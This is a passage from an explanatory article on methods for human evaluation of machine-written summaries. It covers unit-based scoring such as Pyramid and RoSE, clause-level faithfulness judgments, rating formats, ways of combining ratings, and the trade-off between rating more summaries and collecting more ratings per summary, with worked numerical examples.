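Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, had crowd workers write the units and sampled 32 per topic. They didn't merge duplicates, since a fact that several references mention is already more likely to be sampled. Five workers checked each unit. On data from 2006, the resulting system scores correlated with the original Pyramid scores at 0.74, compared with 0.60 for experts' overall ratings. On data from 2005, both correlated at 0.81. The test slightly favours the cheaper method, which, like the Pyramid,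 relied on human reference summaries. For some topics, the sample missed important information.

When Shapira and colleagues repeated the checking for eight systems, scores changed by an average of 10%, compared with 24% in an earlier study of crowd workers' overall ratings. Shapira's team reused the same units, so the 10% doesn't include the effect of having someone else write the units.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, adapted the method to news articles with only one reference summary each. Units therefore can't be weighted by how many references contain them, so all have equal weight. The researchers wrote the units themselves because they thought writing complete lists was too hard for crowd workers. Four workers then checked each summary. Alpha was 0.66, but only after the researchers removed the answers of the worker on each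 article who disagreed with the majority most often. Removing those answers raises agreement whether or not the worker was wrong.

### The RoSE procedure

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, built on this to create RoSE, a collection of about 22,000 scored summaries of news articles and chats. They call their units Atomic Content Units. The procedure has three steps:

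1. One of the researchers splits the reference summary into units. The first unit for each sentence gives its main statement, and each further unit adds one fact, with just enough context to make sense. This takes two to five minutes per reference, and took about 150 hours in total.
2. Mechanical Turk workers who have passed a qualification test see the units, the reference and a machine summary. They mark each unit as present or absent. In the test sets, three workers judge every summary.
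3. The score is the share of units present in the machine summary.

Suppose the reference for the Marlow Bay story is: "Marlow Bay council voted on Tuesday to close its swimming pool in September. Repairs would cost £2.1 million. The council will reconsider if a buyer comes forward." The machine wrote that the council "voted to close its Victorian swimming pool on Tuesday and will sell the building in August".

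| Unit from the reference | In the machine summary? |
|---|---|
| Marlow Bay council voted to close its swimming pool. | Yes |
| The vote took place on Tuesday. | Yes |
| The pool will close in September. | No |
| Repairs would cost £2.1 million. | No |
| The council will reconsider if a buyer comes forward. | No |

The score is 2/5, or 0.40. It would be the same if the machine had left out the invented sale, because raters look only for what the reference contains. The score measures only coverage, so a team that also cares about faithfulness has to measure that separately.

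A summary can also score higher by including more content, so the researchers calculate a second score with a length penalty. A summary no longer than the reference keeps its full score, and a longer one loses more of its score the further it exceeds the reference's length. The researchers set the strength of the penalty separately for each collection so that scores would no longer rise with length. A summary twice as long as its reference keeps 61% of its score for CNN and Daily Mail articles, but only 14% for chats.

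The news penalty is fairly mild. Someone who copied out the whole Marlow Bay story would match all five units and still score 0.73. But the penalty can change a comparison between systems. Without it, one news system that wrote 78 words on average scored 44.5 out of 100, and another that wrote 56 scored 36.4. With it, they scored 34.9 and 34.1. All the news systems are now obsolete.

### Agreement and sample size in RoSE

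Krippendorff's alpha for RoSE's workers was about 0.75, both for single units and for whole summaries. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues compare this with 0.49 for the crowd workers in SummEval, an earlier collection of rated news summaries. The comparison is loose because SummEval's workers scored whole summaries from 1 to 5 on several dimensions, while RoSE's workers looked for short statements in a short text. People would probably agree more about whether a summary mentions £2.1 million than about how relevant it is.

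The RoSE team also made a better comparison by having workers from the same pool score summaries of 100 of the news articles from 1 to 5 for how similar their content was to the reference. Alpha was only 0.27. Since the raters and references were comparable, judging one unit at a time probably explains much of the higher alpha.

However, the workers received ready-made units. People disagree about which facts in a story matter and where one fact ends and the next begins, and a researcher had already decided both. So part of the gain in agreement comes from taking these decisions away from the raters, and the alpha of 0.75 doesn't include any disagreement they might have had about them.

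The broad similarity scores were still useful for comparing systems. Averaged over the 100 articles, they had a correlation of 0.76 with the length-adjusted unit scores across 12 systems.

A study with high agreement can still be too small to detect a real difference between two systems. The chance of detecting one is called statistical power, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.80. The team estimated that with the 50 to 100 articles typical of recent work, power reached 0.80 only for pairs of systems more than 5 points apart on ROUGE-1, an automatic measure of word overlap with the reference. For systems 1 to 2 points apart, power was about 0.20 with 100 articles and 0.50 with 500. These estimates assume that every pair of systems really differs in quality. If some pairs don't, the estimates are too low, because finding no difference between those pairs is the right result.

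### Ratings without a reference

The correlation of 0.926 that Dai and colleagues cite also comes from the RoSE pool. It is between two sets of scores that workers gave the summaries of the same 100 articles without seeing a reference summary. For the first set, they saw only the summary. For the second, they also saw the article and rated how well the summary captured its key points. Both sets of scores also rose with the length of the summaries, with correlations of 0.833 and 0.875.

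The researchers looked more closely at four workers who had each rated about 20 articles. The ratings a worker gave to summaries when shown the article correlated at 0.404 with the same worker's ratings without the article, but at only 0.188 with other workers' ratings when they were also shown the article. The sample is small, but this suggests that personal taste influenced the ratings more than anything the workers had all noticed in the article.

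One example concerns a football match in which the Arsenal goalkeeper collided with Oscar, a Chelsea player. Raters gave GPT-3's summary an average of 4.00 for capturing the key points, and gave 3.33 to a summary by BRIO, an older system. But GPT-3's summary matched three of the nine units from the reference summary, while BRIO's matched seven.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues conclude that raters' general preferences may be distorting their judgments of content. This is plausible, but a preference for longer summaries isn't necessarily a bias when the question is about coverage. The published averages for the 12 systems imply that longer summaries did contain more of the reference's facts, since unit scores without the penalty also rise with length, with a correlation of about 0.76.

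The length penalty also complicates the comparison. Ratings made with the article had almost no correlation (−0.093) with the length-adjusted unit scores. But the researchers chose the penalty to remove the link between scores and length, so the adjusted scores were unlikely to match ratings that followed length closely. The near-zero correlation therefore isn't good evidence that the raters misjudged the content.

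### What unit scores leave out

A summary's unit score depends on which reference it is scored against. Nenkova and colleagues collected ten human summaries for each of three sets of articles and scored some of them against the others. With a single reference, one summary's score ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8, depending on which reference they used. They also tested how often using fewer references changed the verdict on whether two summaries were equally informative or which was better. Compared with using nine references, the verdict differed 35% of the time with one reference and 10% of the time with five. They recommend using four or five references.

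RoSE uses one reference summary per article, so a summary's score depends partly on which facts that reference includes. Averaging over 500 articles reduces this problem for system scores, but not for the score of any one summary. The problem may be smaller for RoSE's short texts than for Nenkova's summaries, which each had to cover about ten articles in 100 words and so gave their writers much more choice about what to include.

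The reference may not be a good summary, either. When RoSE's workers rated news summaries without being told to treat the references as a standard, they gave the references an average of 2.94 for capturing the key points, compared with 3.76 for GPT-3. But in the more recent *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), raters scored human references higher than five current models for informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. Whether a reference is a fair standard seems to depend on who wrote it and for what purpose.

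The units also depend on who writes them. In early tests, several RoSE researchers wrote units for the same references, and workers agreed with each other about equally well whichever list they checked. But the same summary could still score differently on different lists. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues argue that the choice of units shouldn't favour any system, because every system is scored on the same list. That is reasonable for rankings, but a claim like "this system covers 40% of the important facts" still depends on one person's list.

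Even with detailed guidelines, people may not split a text into the same facts. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), two people independently split three German administrative documents into facts. Their agreement varied widely even after several rounds of work on the guidelines, and so did agreement between people and language models. Three documents are too few to estimate how large the problem usually is.

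Models now often draft the facts to be judged. In *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), which evaluates answers to questions rather than summaries, people edit a model's draft facts and then match them to the answers by hand. Other versions leave the writing, the matching or both to people or to a model. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports results from the version with edited drafts and manual matching, so it is still in use. Editing drafts should save writing time, but the editors start from the facts the model selected as important.

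Another weakness is that every fact has equal weight. In the football example, "Oscar is Brazilian" counts as much as "Chelsea weren't awarded a penalty". In *Consultation Checklists* (2022), a protocol for machine-written medical notes, raters also mark items as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. This is sensible for medicine, but raters must again judge importance, which the yes/no questions were meant to avoid.

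Finally, coherence can't be judged one fact at a time, because it depends on how sentences fit together. Shuffling the sentences of a summary would leave every fact in place and the score unchanged. Nenkova and colleagues assume that a separate evaluation will cover the quality of the writing. The omission matters because one summary can have better content than another but be less coherent. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, the human references led on content, but raters found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent.

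### Faithfulness, clause by clause

Raters can judge faithfulness without a reference summary. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) split machine and human summaries at conjunctions and punctuation, and three raters judged whether the source supported each piece. A summary's score was the share of its pieces that were supported. The study covered 120 summaries of about 200 words each, of science fiction stories from the SQuALITY collection and biomedical papers from PubMed. Other raters scored each of the same summaries as a whole.

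The table shows how much raters' scores for the same summary varied (the average standard deviation on a 100-point scale).

| Summaries | Rated as a whole | Rated clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Agreement improved most for the stories, but that comparison was also the least controlled. The whole-summary ratings for the stories came from an earlier study, whose raters had different backgrounds and used a scale from 1 to 100. For the biomedical papers, raters used a five-point scale.

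Raters can also give similar scores without finding the same errors. Suppose one rater rejects the third and eighth clauses of a 20-clause summary, and another rejects the eleventh and fifteenth. Both give it 90%, so their scores don't vary, even though they found different errors.

There is better evidence that clause scores are more precise. Krishna and colleagues calculated the correlations between human ratings and automatic measures, and how much uncertainty differences between raters added to them. For the biomedical papers, the average uncertainty was 0.15 with clause scores and 0.35 with whole-summary scores. A correlation doesn't depend on how widely the scores are spread, so this gain can't come simply from a narrower range of scores. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

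The study also tested raters' accuracy directly. The researchers changed names or added negations in 50 clauses of human-written story summaries and left 50 others unchanged. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. This is reassuring, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The test can't show that judging clauses is more accurate than judging whole summaries, because nobody rated whole summaries in it.

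Some raters saw highlighted passages from the source that software had matched to the clause. The highlights didn't help overall. Accuracy was 92%, kappa was 0.64, and the median time per clause rose from 41 to 48 seconds. They did save time on the first five clauses, before raters knew the story well. Most of the raters who answered a questionnaire said they still had to read the whole source.

Judging only a random half of the clauses is a more promising way to save work. The resulting scores ranked summaries much as the full ratings did (Kendall's tau between 0.78 and 0.89), though the variation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. The correlation is somewhat inflated because the full ratings include that half. A random half can also miss the only error in an otherwise faithful summary, which matters more when errors are rare.

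Clause scores still depend on how someone divides the text. The Marlow Bay summary has two main clauses, one about the vote and one about the sale, so a rater who accepts "Victorian" would give it 50%. If the researchers split it into five facts (the vote, its day, the pool's age, the sale and the month of the sale), the same rater would give it 60%. Krishna and colleagues see less reason to split one-sentence summaries like this, which have only two or three clauses to judge.

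### Ranking whole summaries instead

Another option is to have raters compare whole summaries instead of scoring them on a broad scale, which doesn't require anyone to write units. Steen and Markert found that this also works for coherence.

Tang and colleagues compared two ways of rating factual consistency. They used 100 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, with summaries by four systems that are now obsolete. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each block of five articles, seeing all four summaries of each article. They either scored every summary from 1 to 5 or used best-worst scaling, which meant picking the most and least consistent of the four.

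The researchers also tried two variations, a ten-point scale and a version in which workers picked the best and worst summaries and then rated the difference between them on a three-point scale. That rating determined how much their choice counted.

Besides alpha, the table shows split-half reliability, the correlation between the systems' scores from two independent groups of raters.

| Format | Alpha, CNN/Daily Mail | Alpha, XSum | Split-half, CNN/Daily Mail | Split-half, XSum |
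|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Ten-point scale | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst with size of difference | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Best-worst scaling was much more reliable than the Likert scale on CNN/Daily Mail, but on XSum the two basic formats were about equally reliable. The systems' average Likert scores may explain this. On CNN/Daily Mail they all fell between 3.86 and 4.02, which left hardly any difference for a second group of raters to reproduce. On XSum, three systems scored between 3.29 and 3.43 and the fourth only 2.79. With just four systems, one clearly worse system is enough to produce a high correlation between the two groups' ratings.

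Agreement on single summaries was low in every format. With best-worst scaling, raters disagreed about whether a summary was the best, the worst or neither in 75% of cases on CNN/Daily Mail and 70% on XSum. Three raters picking at random would disagree in about 84% of cases.

The split-half figure of 0.88 shows that raters consistently preferred some CNN/Daily Mail systems when they had to choose. They may have noticed small differences in consistency that the Likert scale did not capture. But raters had to pick a summary even when several looked equally faithful, and they may then have picked the one they liked better for other reasons. The study had no gold ratings that could distinguish the two explanations.

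## How many ratings does a summary need, and how are they combined?

Raters disagree about many individual summaries whatever format they use, so researchers often collect several ratings of each summary and combine them into one label or score, a step called aggregation. In the survey by Steen and Markert, 67 of the 95 rating studies stated how many ratings each summary received. Only 5 of those 67 collected a single rating per summary, and most collected two to five.

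Extra ratings of the same summary use money that could pay for rating more summaries. The better choice depends on whether a team needs a reliable label for each summary or only a reliable average for each system.

### Majority votes, averages and weighted votes

Suppose three raters judge whether the source supports everything in the Marlow Bay summary. Ann notices the invented sale and answers no. Ben and Cara skim the story and answer yes.

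A majority vote wrongly labels the summary faithful. An average, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, gives it 0.67. A reader can tell from the average that the raters disagreed, but not whether one of them was careless or two were.

Another method gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate. The classic version comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), and Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, describe it alongside simpler successors. It estimates how often each rater is correct when a summary is faithful and, separately, when it is unfaithful. Suppose the estimates are as follows:

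| Rater | Correct on faithful summaries | Correct on unfaithful summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 95% | 90% |
| Ben | 95% | 40% |
| Cara | 95% | 40% |

If the summary were faithful, the probability of a no from Ann and a yes from both of the others would be 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.045. If it were unfaithful, the probability would be 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.324. If half the summaries in the collection are faithful, the probability that this one is unfaithful is 0.324 / (0.324 + 0.045), or 88%. Ann's no outweighs the two yeses because Ben and Cara also say yes to most unfaithful summaries, which makes their yeses weak evidence that a summary is faithful.

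The result also depends on how common unfaithful summaries are. If 90% of the summaries in the collection are faithful, the probability that this one is unfaithful drops to 44%, and the method labels it faithful, as Ben and Cara did.

Teams rarely know their raters' accuracy in advance. Dawid and Skene's method estimates it from the ratings themselves, typically like this:

1. Take the majority answer for each summary as a provisional label.
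2. For each rater, work out how often they gave each answer to summaries with each provisional label.
3. Use these rates, and the share of summaries with each label, to recalculate the probability that each summary is faithful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

In the first round, Ann's correct answer on the Marlow Bay summary counts against her. She can recover only if other raters agree with her on other summaries. If most raters regularly miss invented facts, the method may label Ann as the unreliable one. Gold ratings can prevent this. Braylan and colleagues cite studies in which even a few gold ratings improved the results, especially when each item had few ratings.

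The method also needs many ratings from each person. On a five-point scale, it estimates 25 rates per rater, one for each combination of right answer and given answer, and 30 rated summaries per person are too few for that. Simpler versions estimate a single accuracy figure per rater.

Braylan and colleagues report that Dawid and Skene's method was among the best in several comparisons across different kinds of data. In *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022), which used image labels with artificial errors, this kind of estimation often left fewer wrong labels than majority voting did. Artificial errors probably suit the method better than real ones, because real raters can share a misunderstanding.

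No way of combining ratings can settle a question that has no single right answer. Braylan and colleagues advise combining labels only when raters have little shared bias, the instructions are clear and the task is more objective than subjective. The question about the invented sale meets the last two conditions, but those about "Victorian" and the missing repair bill don't.

A team that mainly wants to catch errors could also fail a summary whenever any rater fails it. Suppose each of three raters independently catches 60% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly fails 5% of faithful ones. A majority vote would catch 65% of the unfaithful summaries and wrongly fail fewer than 1% of the faithful ones. Failing a summary on any single objection would catch 94% but wrongly fail 14%. The extra wrong fails may be acceptable if someone checks the objections afterwards.

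### Averaging raters who differ in harshness

For Likert ratings, an average uses more of the information than a majority vote. Ratings of 2, 4 and 4 have a majority of 4, but their average is 3.33, which reflects the low rating. But an average also depends on which raters scored the summary. In the medical study by Wallace and colleagues, one doctor's factuality scores averaged 1.62 points higher than the other's, so a summary's score could differ by more than a point depending on which doctor rated it.

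One correction is to convert each rating into a z-score by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. A 3 from a lenient rater who averages 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 becomes −2.4, while a 3 from a harsh rater who averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1 becomes +0.5.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this on machine translations and found that it made system rankings more repeatable. The gain was mostly modest when the work was well distributed, but much larger when some raters did most of the work or saw more output from some systems than from others.

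Using z-scores to correct for harsh raters assumes that all raters saw summaries of similar quality. If one rater happened to get the worst summaries, the correction would raise that rater's scores relative to the others and erase a real difference in quality. Z-scores also have no absolute meaning, so they can't show what share of the summaries is good enough to use.

### How reliability grows with the number of raters

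The Spearman–Brown formula from the study of doctors' ratings gives the reliability of an average of k ratings as k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from real differences between summaries. The remaining 1 − r is error. Averaging k ratings with independent errors divides the error variance by k, so the reliability becomes r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which is the same formula rearranged.

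| Reliability of one rater | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The first few extra ratings help most. If a single rater's reliability is 0.40, going from one rater to three raises reliability by 0.27, while going from five to ten raises it by only 0.10.

A team can also use the formula to work out how many ratings it needs. To reach a reliability of 0.80, it would need 6 ratings per summary if r is 0.40, but 15 if r is 0.22, the alpha for coherence on Steen and Markert's seven-point scale. (Alpha only roughly matches single-rater reliability.) For translation, Graham and colleagues (2015), cited by Riley and colleagues, similarly concluded that scoring a single translation with crowd workers took at least 15 ratings. The five ratings per summary that Rashkin and colleagues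 collected are therefore plenty for some questions but too few for others.

The formula doesn't account for errors that raters share. If every rater overrates fluent summaries, the inflated scores look like a real difference in quality, and averaging more raters makes the scores more precise without removing the error.

### Three labels instead of one at OpenAI

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives one of the few direct measurements of what extra ratings add. Researchers at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Raters chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers used about 64,800 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that predicts which summary people will prefer. They then trained the language models to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. The rating protocol is still a useful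 example, though the models are now obsolete.

In an earlier project of this kind, raters had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. To avoid a repeat, the team proceeded as follows:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, discussed the disagreements and then drafted instructions.
2. New raters completed paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay.
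3. In the main work, raters read each summary before the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. They then saw the post and used a nine-point scale to show which summary they preferred and how confident they were.
4. About 10% to 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure agreement and to show raters where they had disagreed.
5. The researchers occasionally did the task again to check each rater against their own choices. They also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest raters.

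Reading the summary first serves the same purpose as hiding the source did for Rashkin and colleagues.

The team also checked for drift, a gradual change in raters' standards. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one of the models. A change over time in raters' preference for one kind over the other would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the preference stayed roughly constant. This check is sensible and takes little extra work, although it would miss a change that affected both kinds of summary equally.

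On the main subset used to measure agreement, raters chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time, while two researchers agreed 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

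Most comparisons got only one label because the team wanted as many comparisons as possible. Single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time. When three raters judged the same comparison, a majority vote matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time.

If every comparison had a fixed right answer and raters made independent errors, the gain should have been larger. With p as the probability that one rater is right, a majority of three is right with probability:

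p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case where all three are right, and the second covers the three ways in which exactly two are. When p is 0.72, the result is about 0.81, a gain of 9 points instead of 5.

One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the researchers made mistakes too. If two researchers agree 73% of the time and err independently, each must be right about 84% of the time. A rater who matches them 72% of the time would then be right about 82.4% of the time, because the researcher is the one who is wrong in some of the mismatches. The table compares the results under the two sets of assumptions.

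| | Researchers always right | Researchers right 84% of the time | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater matches a researcher | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Majority of three matches a researcher | 81% | 78% | 77% |
| Two raters match each other | 60% | 71% | 72% |

The first column can't be right, because raters with independent errors and 72% accuracy would agree with each other only 60% of the time. The second column fits the reported figures well. It also implies that taking the majority of three ratings raised accuracy from about 82% to about 92%, which is more than the 5-point gain suggests. Even a perfect label would match a researcher only 84% of the time, so most of the improvement doesn't show up in agreement with researchers.

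This calculation is rough because the 73% comes from a narrower set of comparisons than the other figures, and because it treats all comparisons as equally hard. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, point out that majority voting improves accuracy less when items differ in difficulty. Suppose raters are right 94% of the time on half the comparisons and 50% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 72%, but a majority of three is right only about 74% of the time, because voting doesn't improve accuracy on comparisons where raters do no better than chance.

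Raters may also have shared a preference that the researchers didn't have, such as for longer summaries. That too would make raters agree and limit what a vote could correct. The published figures aren't enough to separate this from the other explanations.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried leaving out some of the training data, but dropping the raters who agreed least with the others did not improve the reward model. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but keeping them was still better than dropping them. The team had already dismissed its worst raters, so those who remained may have been good enough for the extra data to outweigh their errors. This fits a result in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, where Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) proved that labelling many training examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly if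 the labellers are accurate enough. These results don't show that disputed comparisons are harmless in training.

### More ratings or more summaries?

When a team wants to know how good a system is on average, its result can be off for two reasons. It may have picked articles on which the system does unusually well or badly, and the raters may have made errors. If N is the number of summaries, k is the number of ratings per summary, Vdoc is the variance of true quality between summaries and Verr is the variance of rating errors, then the variance of the system's average score is:

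Vdoc/N + Verr/(N × k)

The first term shrinks only if more summaries are rated, because each summary's quality counts once no matter how many people rate it. The second term depends on the total number of ratings, N × k. With a fixed budget, dividing the ratings differently doesn't change the second term, but the first term is smallest when each summary gets only one rating.

Suppose both variances are 0.5 and the team can afford 300 ratings.

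| Design | Variance from summaries | Variance from rating errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 summaries, one rating each | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0033 |
| 100 summaries, three ratings each | 0.0050 | 0.0017 | 0.0067 |

The variance doubles with three ratings per summary. To match the precision of the first design, the team would have to rate 200 summaries three times each, or 600 ratings in total.

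The difference is smaller when summaries vary little in quality. If Vdoc is 0.1 and Verr is 0.9, the totals are 0.0033 and 0.0040. The difference also tends to be smaller when the team compares systems that summarize the same articles, because a difficult article lowers both scores and this largely cancels out when the team subtracts one from the other. One system may still handle a particular article better than the other. Rating more articles averages out these differences, but rating the same articles again doesn't.

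Steen and Markert checked this by drawing small samples from their own ratings of summaries, in which the raters had either separate articles or shared ones. For the same number of ratings, samples with separate articles always reproduced the system scores from the full study at least as well, and usually better. Separate articles also gave more statistical power in simulations. The advantage was largest when the budget was small.

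Riley and colleagues found the same for translation, using nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. They simulated studies by sampling from these ratings. They then measured how often a repeat study would put all the significantly different systems in the same order, though a repeatable order can still be wrong. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more repeatable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. These were experienced raters, and Riley and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for others.

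Dorner and Hardt proved a related theorem about programs that give yes/no answers. It would apply to a team that compares the accuracy of two automatic fact-checkers by checking their answers against human labels of summaries. If the budget is large enough, collecting one label per item gives the team the best chance of picking the better program. Collecting three labels per item reduces the effect of label errors, which increases the measured gap between the programs by a factor of at most 1.5. But the team can then afford only a third as many items, which increases the random error by a factor of about 1.73 (the square root of 3). The theorem can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse program, or if new items are expensive to obtain.

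The second exception often matters for summaries, because a new article can involve costs besides the rating itself. In RoSE, for instance, a researcher first had to split each reference summary into facts. If preparing a new summary costs as much as c ratings, the variance is lowest with about this many ratings per summary:

k = √(c × Verr / Vdoc)

If the variances are equal and preparation costs as much as four ratings, two ratings per summary would be best. A team may also run out of summaries. If a hospital has only 100 to assess, rating each one three times instead of once reduces the variance in the example from 0.0100 to 0.0067.

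Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that adding ratings per item often helps more than adding items. They simulated comparisons between two models, using collections of labels for toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. The best number of ratings per item depended mainly on how they scored the models. When a model only had to match the most common human answer, one or two ratings per item gave the clearest results for four of the five sets of labels. When it had to match the whole spread of answers, the best number was between 40 and 240.

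This makes sense, because no one can measure a spread of opinion from one rating. A team that wants to know what share of readers would miss the £2.1 million repair bill has to ask many of them. But some of the best designs in the simulation were extreme. For toxic comments, the best design for matching the spread used 120 ratings per item and 1,000 ratings in total, enough for only about eight comments. The simulation made the worse model slightly worse on every item, so a few items could reveal the difference. A real summarizer may do well on most articles and invent a sale in one of them, which a study of eight articles would probably miss.

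### The danger of having few raters in total

The variance formula treats every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, the same few people often do all the work, and their habits affect many ratings at once. With M raters who each do an equal share, and a variance of Vrater between their personal averages, the variance of a system's average score becomes:

Vdoc/N + Vrater/M + Verr/(N × k)

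Suppose that, of the 0.5 that counted as rating error before, 0.1 comes from lasting differences between raters and 0.4 from errors that change from one rating to the next. With 300 summaries rated once each, the results are:

| Raters in total | Variance from raters | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0333 | 0.0363 |
| 60 | 0.0017 | 0.0047 |
| 300 | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |

With three raters, almost all the uncertainty comes from who they are, and rating thousands more summaries would hardly reduce it. Mei and colleagues found that the median number of raters in recent papers on long generated texts was also three.

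When the same raters judge every system, their general harshness cancels out of the comparison, but a preference for one system's style doesn't. If two of three raters like short sentences, a system that writes short sentences will win on article after article. Hundreds of ratings can make this result look reliable even though it reflects the taste of two people.

Steen and Markert designed their study to avoid this. They divided 100 news articles into 20 blocks of five, with five summaries per article. Three raters judged all 25 summaries in a block, and nobody worked on more than one block. For each dimension and rating format, this gave 1,500 judgments from 60 people.

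They then used the Likert ratings to estimate how much raters differed in harshness and in their preferences among systems, and how much each system's results varied between articles. With these estimates, they simulated studies in which all systems were equally good on average. Each study had 100 articles and three ratings per summary, but the total number of raters varied from 3 to 300. A sound test at the usual 5% level should report a difference between equal systems in only 5% of studies.

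The standard t-test gave a false positive in about 40% of the studies with three raters, eight times the intended rate. The result was the same for a randomization test, which repeatedly shuffles the ratings between systems to see what difference chance would produce. Both tests treated ratings by the same person as independent. Even with 60 raters, the false-positive rate was about 3 percentage points too high. The rate was correct only when each rater judged a single article and the researchers averaged the ratings for each article before testing.

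The problem probably affects many published results. Of the 95 studies in the survey, 34 used a t-test or analysis of variance, which make the same assumption, and 47 used no significance test. Only 37 gave the total number of raters, and 25 of those had five or fewer. However, the 40% rate comes from untrained crowd workers judging coherence and repetition. Well-trained raters who differ less would cause fewer false positives.

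Steen and Markert recommend two solutions. The first is a mixed-effects model, which estimates differences among raters and among articles as well as among systems, so the team doesn't mistake one person's taste for a general result. The second is to average the ratings in each block and test those averages, which are independent because the blocks share neither raters nor articles. Using blocks requires planning, because they won't be separate if crowd workers can rate as many summaries as they like.

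Neither solution makes up for a lack of raters. In further simulations with 100 articles and three ratings per summary, power dropped sharply when only a few people did the rating. Testing by block lost the most power, because three raters who judge everything form a single block, which leaves nothing to compare.

How a team assigns the work also matters. Riley and colleagues found that rankings were much more repeatable when the same rater judged every system's output for a given document. In their English–German data, this roughly doubled the chance that a repeat study would confirm all the significant differences. It costs nothing extra, and it prevents one system from winning because it got the lenient raters. They also recommend giving every rater an equal share of the work. Equal shares helped in the English–German data, but very unequal shares did better in the English–Chinese data.

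### How few articles can separate two systems?

*How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) concludes that about 50 articles are enough to tell which of two systems people prefer. The study compared three now-obsolete models (FlanT5-XXL, StableLM and GPT-4) on 100 articles from each of three news collections. Three freelancers ranked the summaries for two of the collections, and one ranked them for the third.

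The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of 25 and of 50 articles from each set of 100 and checked whether the same system won. They report that no sample of 50 reversed any result, but the most extreme samples of 25 reversed a few.

This is surprising for the closest pair, StableLM and FlanT5. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, raters preferred StableLM only 54% of the time. If each article gives one verdict, random samples of 50 should favour FlanT5 roughly a quarter of the time. Averaging three raters would make this less common, but it should still happen in some of the 1,000 samples.

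The samples also came from the same 100 articles and the same raters, so the test can show whether 50 articles give the same result as the full 100, but not whether that result is correct. A win rate of 54% on 100 articles has a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 64%, so either system could be better.

The number of articles a team needs depends mostly on how much the systems differ. The table gives the approximate number for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, assuming one independent comparison per article and no ties.

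| True win rate of the better system | Articles needed |
|---|---|
| 54% | 1,220 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 79% | 21 |

So 50 articles are enough when one system wins about 70% of the time. In the same study, GPT-4 beat StableLM 79% of the time, a difference that a small test could easily have shown. But 50 articles are far too few for close competitors, which agrees with the power analysis for RoSE. Shaib and colleagues note that small samples can't measure how strong a preference is.

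Their other main finding, that preferences can change with the question, is a reason not to spend the whole budget on one question. When they asked which summary best captured the main details, StableLM beat GPT-4 76% of the time, though it had lost 79% of the overall comparisons. When they asked raters to imagine monitoring the news for important world events, a narrow preference for StableLM over FlanT5 became a narrow preference for FlanT5. More ratings would have made these results more precise, but wouldn't have shown which question matters to the people who will use the summaries.

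A team comparing many systems can also collect fewer ratings for the weak ones. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first tests every system on a few items, then repeatedly chooses which system to rate next. One version chooses systems in proportion to 1 divided by their current rank. With five systems and 300 further ratings, the top system would get about 131 ratings and the last about 26 if the ranks stayed the same.

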